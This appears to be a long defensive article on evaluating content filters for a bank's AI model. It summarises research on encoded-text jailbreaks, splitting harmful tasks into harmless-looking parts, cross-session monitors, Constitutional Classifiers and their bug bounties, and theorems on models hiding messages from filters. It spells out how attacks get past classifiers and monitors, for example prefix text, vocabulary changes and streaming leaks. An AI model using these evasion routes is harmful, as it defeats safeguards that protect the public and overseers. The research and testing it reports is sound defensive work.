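Harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. When the requests were written in look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. Qwen2.5 7B kept a gap of 61 points. These are refusals by the chat models, but the bank can calculate this gap for its filter by subtracting the false-positive rate from recall. The bank should encode equal numbers of forbidden and permitted questions and compare the resulting gap with the one for plain text.

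The wording around the encoded text can also trigger a refusal. Encoded test prompts usually come with a note saying that the text is encoded and asking the model to work with it. When the researchers put plain text inside the same note, they found that on two of the four models the note narrowed the gap more than the altered letters did. The bank should include this control, because otherwise it may conclude that its filter can read a cipher when the filter has only reacted to the word "decode".

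Neither this study nor the tests of decoders measured false alarms on real code or data files. Yang and colleagues' published scores imply that the system wrongly flagged about 1% of 2,000 harmless prompts, but all of these prompts were in plain text. Ahmed and colleagues' rule for spotting Base64 looks far too loose, because it triggers on any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, including ordinary words such as "bank". A better rule would require a long unbroken string that decodes to readable text.

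How much harm false alarms do depends on the product. Suppose a coding assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, and 30,000 of them contain something no decoder can turn into readable text, such as an image or an encryption key. If 30 of those hide a forbidden request, blocking all 30,000 would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The bank might receive only 200 unreadable messages in a million and could ask all 200 customers to rephrase. The coding assistant needs a less disruptive response, such as letting the message through and checking the answer more closely.

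Normalisation can also damage harmless text in other scripts. Stripping combining marks can delete vowels from Hindi, replacing Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters garbles Russian, and removing invisible characters can break Persian spelling, which ordinarily uses one. The bank can limit the damage by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, and by giving the normalised copy only to the classifier and the original to the assistant. The filter should also skip the alphabet-shifting step when it already recognises the message's language, because a language detector may mistake a shifted version of a French message for English.

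Before any of these rules can block a message, the bank should run them silently on a few weeks of real traffic and have someone read what they would have blocked. Synthetic questions are unlikely to include pasted payment references, broken email formatting or a customer's surname typed partly in Greek letters.

### What an encoding costs the attacker

A model that spends effort on decoding may answer less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test with four options per question. The model normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that scattered the request over several passages and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the fair comparison is between the scores above that level:

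Share of ability kept = (score under attack − 25) / (normal score − 25)

(32.3 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 15%

(49 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 49%

One attack removed most of the ability the test can measure, while the other removed about half. Anthropic's researchers found this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of that ability.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

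Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under attack is calculated only from the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as lost ability. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so it gives losses of 56% and 34% for the two attacks on Opus 4, instead of 85% and 51% with the correction.

The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology and then attacked them. The loss reached 92% on mathematics when another language model kept rewriting the prompt until the target answered. The loss was small when the attacker changed the system prompt, fine-tuned the model to answer again or filled the prompt with examples of answered questions. A bank customer normally can't change the system prompt or fine-tune the model. She could supply the examples, but that method worked less than 20% of the time in the biology test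 with Llama 3.1 70B.

Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that a more capable Claude model lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of attack. A better model can decode a cipher more reliably, but it can't restore information that a careless rewriting has removed from the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

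The loss also depends on the type of task. Averaged over the Claude models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, the average loss from some of the jailbreaks was 40%. These percentages are not corrected for guessing, so the true losses are somewhat larger. Many tax questions need little more than recall, so the bank can expect encoding to spoil few of the answers.

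Zhu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks get past a filter, using 25 harmful biology prompts and Anthropic's own deployed classifier. Complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of the prompts through, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Most other jailbreaks rarely got through. The exception was an automated search for text to place before the question, which got 92–100% of the prompts through and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. The added text makes the classifier miss the harmful question but leaves the question itself unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode.

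An attacker can choose the working method that reduces the model's ability least, so the average loss is a poor guide to safety. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. A weak assistant may still lose ability when using a hard cipher. The bank can measure that loss more easily than a biology lab can, because many tax questions have known answers.

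Suppose the assistant, with its filter off, answers 90 of 100 plain tax questions correctly. With the filter on and the same questions written in a cipher, it answers 20, 12 of them correctly. Accuracy on answered questions falls from 90% to 60%, a relative loss of (90 − 60) / 90, or about 33%. But the customer gets 12 correct answers instead of 90, mostly because the filter blocked the questions or the assistant couldn't read them. If a new assistant reads the cipher perfectly, only the filter will still protect against questions written in it.

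## Testing against tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Unlike encoding, task-splitting doesn't need to disguise the text, because each question looks harmless on its own. From three separate answers, the bank's customer might learn that her workroom takes up 20% of her flat, that 20% of her £15,000 yearly rent is £3,000, and what "used only for work" usually means. Together, these answers give her most of what she needs to claim her tax deduction, even though the assistant has never discussed tax.

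The bank's rule permits each of these messages, and flatmates dividing the rent ask for the same sums. A filter could therefore score 100% on a test set of single messages and still miss every split task.

How much the filter has to read depends on where the parts are.

| Where the parts are | Who combines them | What a filter must read to see the whole |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The assistant | The full prompt and the answer |
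| One conversation | The assistant or the user | Every message so far |
| Several sessions or accounts | The user | Records of other sessions, and evidence that they belong together |
| Several AI models | The user or another model | Records that other companies hold |

A task split within a single prompt is the easiest kind of split to catch because the filter receives all the parts at once. The filter must still put them together, as with the attacks on Opus 4 that scattered a request over several passages.

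### How harmless the parts look

For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful office tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or falsifying records. A language model split each task into six parts on average. Three guard models, given one part at a time, rated about 97% of the parts harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed.

The researchers then gave seven agents both the whole tasks and the split versions, clearing the conversation after each part. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one part in only 6–17% of them and fully completed 43–68%. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the software.

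Other studies found more resistance. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful requests into five neutral-sounding questions, and eight models answered about 90% of these without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% outright but partly refused another 19%. A partial refusal can still contain a usable fragment, so a tester should read it before counting it as a block. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used hard biology questions, and GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts. Results probably depend on both the subject and the quality of the splitting, so the bank should test with its own tasks.

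### Measuring what the parts add up to

If every answer is permitted, counting forbidden answers tells a tester nothing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much the answers help someone else answer a forbidden question. They took multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry and recorded the probability that a small model, playing the attacker, gave to the correct option before and after it read the guarded model's answers:

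Leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If the answers raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the leakage is 0.75 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. By the ratio alone, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would score the same as one from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying the log of the ratio by p_after gives about 0.02 for the first rise and 1.98 for the second.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for task-splitting and 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Splitting also triggered fewer filter flags per attack, 0.34 compared with 1.15. In chemistry, the difference in leakage with this attacker was too small to be reliable.

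Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split each of 300 tasks between two models. Each task called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote a sound program, which gave its filter nothing harmful to block, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards then added the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded together in 43% of cases, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% when paired with Claude. GPT-4 judged the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

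These comparisons all depend on what the attacker could do without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues call the difference uplift:

Uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate without it

The test used 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, chosen because weak models got them wrong and well-guarded models refused them. Several strong models had to agree on each answer, but no expert confirmed it. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% with the best ordinary jailbreak, and 50.6% with the best version of splitting. Ordinary jailbreaks worked better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that a model would answer anyway, so it helps an attacker mainly when the model refuses the direct question.

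The bank can measure uplift with tax problems that have known answers. Suppose testers solve 70 of 100 problems with a search engine alone, and 74 when they can also ask the assistant split questions. The uplift is only 4 percentage points, however many parts the filter let through. The test should also include innocent sessions that contain the same parts, such as the flatmates' questions about rent.

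### Why adding up the scores goes wrong

An obvious remedy is to let suspicion accumulate. Suppose the filter gives each of ten messages a 10% chance of belonging to a forbidden project, and the bank blocks at 50%. Judged singly, all ten get through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one message belongs to such a project is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The running total would pass 50% at the seventh message.

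But the chances are probably not independent. All ten messages come from one customer, and the filter may have scored each at 10% for the same reason, such as a mention of rent. If she is just dividing the bills, all ten are innocent. In the extreme case, where the messages are either all innocent or all part of the project, the probability stays at 10% however many she sends. From the scores alone, we can only tell that the true probability could be anywhere between 10% and 65%.

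The formula also penalises long sessions. If every message scores just 1%, the total reaches 50% after 69 messages, so the bank would block any customer who sends the assistant enough messages. A new message can never lower the total, even if it makes an innocent explanation far more likely.

A better method starts with the odds that a session is forbidden. For each message, it multiplies those odds by how many times more common the message is in forbidden projects than in ordinary sessions. If one session in 1,000 is forbidden, the odds start at 1 to 999. Ten messages that are each twice as common in forbidden projects multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes them about even. A message more typical of ordinary sessions lowers the odds. But this method too exaggerates the risk if the ten messages repeat the same evidence. The bank would also need many labelled sessions to estimate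 the ratios.

### Judging the running conversation

A sequential monitor reads the messages together each time a new one arrives, so it doesn't need to combine scores. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) re-tested its prompts against other designs on the same collection of split tasks. They turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks into full conversations between a user and an AI agent, and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

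The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. A first flag counts as well timed if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the combined aim | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
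| Quoted passages from the conversation, picked out in a separate step | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages so far, with two of the 2025 prompts | 94–95% | 14–26% |

Context clearly helps, but most monitors flagged too early, often at a harmless preparatory step. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing the thresholds on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

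The 78% for single messages looks surprisingly high given how poorly the guards did on split office tasks. This monitor read the agent's actions instead of the user's requests, and in many of these conversations the agent did something plainly harmful well before the end. The bank's customer asks for sums and definitions throughout, so a single-message monitor would see much less evidence of harm.

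A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking, so the bank could only use such a monitor to pick conversations for a closer check. The monitors also reacted to requests that the agent had declined. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

### Linking sessions and accounts

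A user can escape a conversation monitor by opening a new chat, unless the provider keeps a record for each account. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent messages. A user can push suspicious messages out of that window by asking enough harmless questions, so they replaced it with a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious messages, however old. With this buffer, Llama 3 70B ranked a random misuser above a random honest user 86% of the time, compared with 71% for single messages. A fine-tuned Llama Guard improved only from 76% to 79%, and large numbers of harmless questions still caused many false alarms.

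The user may also spread the parts across several accounts. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had targeted about thirty organisations by giving its coding agent small jobs that each seemed innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues automated this step in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). Their monitor groups messages of similar meaning from all users, and when a group collects enough suspicious ones, a language model reads them together.

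When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, this monitor caught 81–87% of split cyberattacks at a false-positive rate of 2.4–3.1%, while a standard monitor caught 75% at a rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, this monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Harmful conversations are likely to be much rarer than that in real traffic. Six people spent two months attacking the system and found that a change of vocabulary could scatter related messages across different groups, the same weakness that lets a paraphrase past an embedding filter. The researchers then made the monitor check several neighbouring groups.

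Grouping by meaning works only if the parts resemble each other, and a question about floor area doesn't resemble one about the phrase "used only for work". In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place parts close together when they serve the same harmful aim. Without any account information, their system caught over 76% of harmful aims that weren't in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

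A later study with the same lead author shows how much such results depend on the harmless traffic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that three accounts asking for three parts leave the same log whether they belong to one attacker or three strangers. No analysis of the log can tell these cases apart, so the provider can only block a necessary part for everyone who requests it. If harmless and attacking requests look alike and the attacker gets one attempt per part, the lowest success rate that the provider can guarantee for every task is:

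Attack success = 1 − B / D

B is the number of harmless requests the provider blocks. D is the number it must block to stop every task, if for each task it blocks the necessary part that the fewest honest users request. The researchers collected 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts, which gave D = 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. Halving the attacker's chance of success on each task would mean blocking about 9%. Stopping only the quarter of the tasks that require the fewest blocked requests would mean blocking 2.2%. These figures assume that the filter always recognises what each message asks for.

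Real filters did worse. The researchers allowed them to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, no practical defence within those limits cut attack success below 97.6%, and TwinGate stopped no attacks. This test is much harder than TwinGate's own test because it includes harmless requests for exactly the same parts as the attacks. These harmless requests are synthetic, though, so the study can't show how often honest users make them.

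### Identity checks, limits on use and privacy

Split tasks are easier to stop if honest users keep recognisable accounts and attackers have to open new ones. Sun and colleagues calculate that an ideal filter could then stop every task while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same parts, provided the attacker gets a single attempt. Identity checks help because they make new accounts harder to open. The bank has an advantage because it has already identified its customers and can link their sessions. The operator of a public chatbot would have to ask for documents or payment details, which would turn away some honest users.

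Limits on the number of messages do little, because a task may need only a handful of parts. A limit that stopped six questions would stop most ordinary customers too. Limits on repeated attempts are more useful. Suppose a task has four parts and the filter lets each through 30% of the time. If attempts are independent and the attacker gets R attempts per part:

Attack success = (1 − 0.7^R)^4

This gives under 1% for one attempt, 48% for five and 89% for ten. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each verdict which kinds of request pass. The bank could transfer a conversation to an employee after two or three blocked requests. Closing the account would be too harsh, because honest customers also try again when a filter wrongly blocks them.

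Linking messages raises privacy concerns that single-message filters avoid. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a bank's records are especially revealing because questions about money can disclose a divorce, an illness or a second job. A buffer of 30 messages stores less than a full history but may keep the most sensitive messages. Comparing accounts is more intrusive, because a customer could come under suspicion for something a stranger wrote.

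The bank can reduce customers' loss of privacy by deleting records after a fixed period and letting staff read only flagged conversations. A shorter period protects customers better, but the monitoring then misses tasks spread over a longer time. It's also hard to judge whether the monitoring justifies the loss of privacy, since measuring how common split tasks are requires access to the same private logs.

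### Parts that anyone can get

The strongest objection to all these defences is that people can get many of the parts elsewhere. If the assistant refuses to work out 20% of £15,000, the customer can use the calculator on her phone. The refusal barely slows her down, and it also denies help to every honest customer who needs a percentage. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that any mechanism guaranteeing a limit on leakage must also withhold useful information from honest users. In their example, the system randomly withholds answers, and does so more often when an answer could reveal more.

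Some filters can still help against split tasks, because an attacker turns to a guarded model for the parts that are hard to get elsewhere. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, the weak models could not answer the biology questions without the stronger model's help, so withholding that help would have made a difference. The developer has to block only one necessary part, ideally one that is hard to find elsewhere and that few honest users request. If no part meets both conditions, a content filter can offer little protection, and the developer has to control who can use the model instead.

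For the bank, the obvious candidate is whether the customer's own room qualifies for the deduction. Answering that is already tax advice, so the bank can apply its rule without monitoring across messages. If she works out the rest from sums and definitions, the bank hasn't advised her, and it can reasonably allow those parts. The developer of a biology model can't allow the parts on the same grounds, because a dangerous result does the same harm whoever put it together.

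## What a filter that reads only the answer can catch

The bank's customer can reword, translate or encode her question about the home office, but she still wants an answer she can use. If she asks in Morse code and the assistant replies in English that she may deduct a fifth of her rent, an output classifier can recognise the reply as tax advice without decoding the question. The filter only has to recognise one kind of text, rather than every possible disguise for a question. Split tasks are the exception, because each answer is only a sum or a definition.

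The customer also has less control over the answer than over the question. She can keep rewording the question until it passes a prompt filter, but the assistant writes the answer, so she can influence it only indirectly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this advantage in *Constitutional Classifiers*. At Anthropic, they trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers, then tested both on jailbreaks whose techniques were missing from the training data. The classifier that read answers did better on these jailbreaks than on familiar kinds. One likely reason is that the new techniques changed the prompts but left the answers much like those in training. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that some of the jailbreaks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. A jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact would not have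 this second effect.

### Answers that hide their meaning

The customer can also ask for a disguised reply. If she asks for Base64, the filter can decode the reply as it would a prompt, without access to her request.

Other replies are readable but mean little on their own. Suppose she tells the assistant to answer only yes or no, and it replies "Yes." That word is tax advice if she asked about her home office, but ordinary customer service if she asked whether the branch opens on Saturdays. Training can't help an output classifier tell the two replies apart, because the text is identical. A code agreed in the prompt, such as calling income tax "the garden", makes longer replies ambiguous in the same way.

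An output classifier therefore works better against long answers than short ones. The answer to a tax question may be one word, but a laboratory procedure may need pages of exact detail, and a model tends to make mistakes when it has to write that much in an improvised code.

### From written rules to a streaming filter

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of what is forbidden and allowed in a subject. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The allowed list is essential for limiting false alarms.

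A language model with no training in refusing requests then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent more attacks. They also added harmless questions and answers collected from contractors. When the rules change, a developer can generate new training data from the new list without waiting for real examples of the forbidden requests.

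An output classifier can miss coded answers because it works only on answers whose meaning is clear from the text itself. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt.

Most chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Training compares the label of the whole answer, y, with the estimate p_t at every token t:

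Loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_text measures how well the classifier predicts the next token. Including L_text with weight λ helps keep the classifier from fitting the labels too closely.

A classifier can end up with the right score and still have cut off a harmless answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens. The last score is correct, but the system has already stopped at the second. As training goes on, the team therefore gradually replaces each score s_t with the highest score so far:

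p_t = max(s_1, …, s_t)

The three estimates become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the false alarm also counts against the classifier at every later token. The team makes the change gradually because, after it, only the highest-scoring token affects training, which can make training unstable.

A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. It blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the part that a user would already have seen was harmful. The bank should expect a higher share, because an answer that starts "Yes, you can deduct" gives the advice in its first few words. Since the bank's answers are short, it can hold each one back until the classifier has read all of it, and customers will wait only a little longer.

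### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that would get answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400).

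A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model would typically cover. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half of an unguarded model's detail. When the grader required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

These results are strong, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot because it would turn away so many ordinary users.

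The best reports also succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, while others got very long answers that happened to include enough points from the list. Many of these answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest.

In one report, what seemed to be a universal jailbreak was caused by a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That could be enough to reveal an entire tax answer, so the bank should check what appears on the customer's screen as well as the classifier's verdict.

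To compare the layers, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer with at least half the usual detail in about 16% of cases. Many prompts had changed the question so much that even this model's answer didn't meet that threshold. Safety training reduced the share to 14%, and adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%. Adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, removing about three quarters of the remaining successes. The comparison didn't include the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show how well a filter that reads only answers would do by itself.

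The team then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects and new thresholds. On automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

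The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but it had a 44% refusal rate. The practical version refused only 0.38% more traffic, but it faced only automated attacks, so no single version achieved both results.

### Two separate classifiers or one exchange classifier

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that attackers could get past the pair of classifiers by scattering the request and disguising the answer, as in the two attacks on Opus 4. This works because the input classifier reads only the prompt, where the fragments look harmless, and the output classifier reads only the answer, whose meaning may depend on the prompt.

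Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer against the conversation so far. Requests split into fragments often become visible in the answer, because the model has to put the fragments together to respond. The exchange classifier needed no special training, since Anthropic simply let its existing input classifier continue reading through the answer.

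The company again paid people to attack both systems, this time with eight questions. It counted a serious failure of the system when an attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from attackers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
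| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier had about half the failure rate and refused fewer ordinary requests, but it cost 50% more to run. Later versions cut the cost by using cheaper classifiers first.

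Besides the small number of failures, another weakness of the comparison is that the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argues that this matters little because its earlier work found that the classifiers affected the whole system's resistance to attack more than the guarded model did. The fall from 14% to 0.5% in the earlier test supports that view. But the choice of model could still make some difference, and it isn't clear in which direction. A more capable model may refuse more attacks by itself, or it may understand more elaborately disguised requests.

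The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answers (a version of Claude Haiku 3.5) than the older system did. This is why it took more compute to run, and it may also explain part of the improvement. A cleaner test would give the same classifier the same answers with and without the prompts.

The bank can see without that test that its filter should read the question, because a reply of "Yes" can't be judged on its own. But an exchange classifier also reads any text the customer wrote to confuse it. Zhu and colleagues found that putting the right text in front of a harmful question could make a classifier miss it almost every time. An output-only classifier doesn't read that text. The bank can run the two classifiers side by side, though Anthropic tested the exchange classifier alone.

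### Policies that no program can decide

Better training might reduce these failures further, but several theorems rule out a perfect filter under certain assumptions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly sort all programs by whether they have a certain behaviour, if some have it and others don't. An assistant's answer can contain a program, so no filter can always determine whether that program does something forbidden.

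The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the bank had a perfect filter for programs that print tax advice. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A without printing anything and then prints tax advice. The new program prints the advice only if A finishes, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every A, so the perfect filter can't exist.

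*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this to any rule about a model's answers. A rule is decidable if some program can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that behave in a certain way generally isn't. If a model can produce every text of any length, an error-free filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, and every filter for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many texts.

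The theorem doesn't show that a filter for a real assistant must make mistakes, because it doesn't cover answers with a maximum length, which real answers have. Only finitely many such answers are possible, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a table with a verdict for each. That table would be too large to write out, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that judging what programs do remains hard in practice, as it is in virus scanning.

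A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple example. Their filter uses a finite collection of texts that covers 99.9% of what the model normally produces. It lets through the permitted texts in the collection and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of answers. There is no general method for building this filter, because someone has to label the collection correctly. Like a filter that refuses text it can't read, it accepts some false alarms on unusual text to avoid misses.

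### Codes that the filter doesn't know

Glukhov and colleagues have a second theorem that does apply to answers of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes to its answer.
2. If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the user can turn back into the original.
3. The filter reads only the answer and doesn't know which transformations the user knows.

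Under these assumptions, a filter must either block every answer or allow every answer. Suppose the bank allows "The branch opens at nine" but forbids "You can deduct your home office." One reversible transformation swaps these two sentences and leaves all others unchanged. A customer who knows this transformation can read the sentence about opening hours as the tax advice. Under the second assumption, the bank must therefore forbid the sentence about opening hours too. The same argument applies to every other sentence the bank allows.

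The proof is correct, but the second assumption is much stricter than a real filter needs to be. It requires the filter to block a sentence about opening hours because somebody might have given it a secret meaning, however unlikely. In practice, the customer has to explain the code to the assistant, usually in the same conversation. An exchange classifier can read the explanation, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that also read the input.

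A filter that also reads the input can still fail, because the explanation may itself be a program whose result is hard to predict without running it. Language models often make mistakes when they carry out such instructions on their own, so the first assumption may not hold, but it is more likely to hold for a model that can run code. The bank's assistant probably doesn't need to run code for customers, so the bank can remove this risk by leaving out the code tool.

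Refusing unreadable text rules out most ciphers but not codes built from ordinary sentences. The bank could limit those by allowing only a fixed list of replies. If each reply can be one of K sentences, it can carry at most:

Information per reply = log₂ K bits

Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which only two replies are permitted. A user could still extract any text, one bit per question, by having one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1. At 8 bits per character, a text of 1,200 characters would take 9,600 questions. With 1,000 permitted replies, each reply carries about 10 bits, so the same text would take about 960 questions. A more efficient encoding would reduce both numbers, but the bank could easily notice a customer who sent hundreds of odd questions.

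This means a long text takes many replies to extract, but a yes-or-no answer is one bit and takes only one. A limit on the number of messages does little against tasks split into a handful of parts, but it would help much more against extracting a long text this way.

### Filters that run out of time

A perfect filter might exist but take far too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study this possibility using time-lock puzzles. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set, much longer time to solve, even with many computers working together. In the best-known version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver must then work out:

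r^(2^t) mod n

This means starting with r and squaring it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Every squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help much. The maker has a shortcut because she knows p and q, so she can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, the exponent falls from 1,024 to 4. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades without success.

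Ball and colleagues first apply the puzzles to prompts. They prove that, if such puzzles are secure, then for some model, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on the random choices a program makes when it writes an ordinary prompt. An attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits, so the attacker can use those digits to choose the prompt's words, and the finished prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle.

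The theorem about answers uses the same trick. For any model whose answers vary enough, there is another model that hides harmful messages in its word choices, and a measure of harm that takes those messages into account. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. The theorem also covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, such as exchange classifiers. Refusing unreadable text doesn't help, because the messages are hidden in normal-looking prose.

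But the theorem applies only to a model built to hide messages in this way, which an ordinary assistant isn't. It also uses an unusual measure of harm. Judging a message harmful by that measure requires solving the puzzle, which in the main version would take far longer than any practical computation. A customer who couldn't solve the puzzle would learn nothing from the answer. If the puzzle were easier, a customer with enough time could recover the message, but a filter given enough time might recover it too.

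Ball and colleagues concede that their model for the prompt theorem may be contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason for caution if a company filters a model it doesn't trust, since someone could have trained that model to hide messages.

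Ball and colleagues' theorems show that no filter of this kind works for every possible model. They don't show that every filter fails for the models people use, so the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than its proof. Ball and colleagues also point out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A sentence that tells a customer what she can deduct is fairly easy to recognise, but a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients, one of their examples, is much harder.

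### Making misuse expensive

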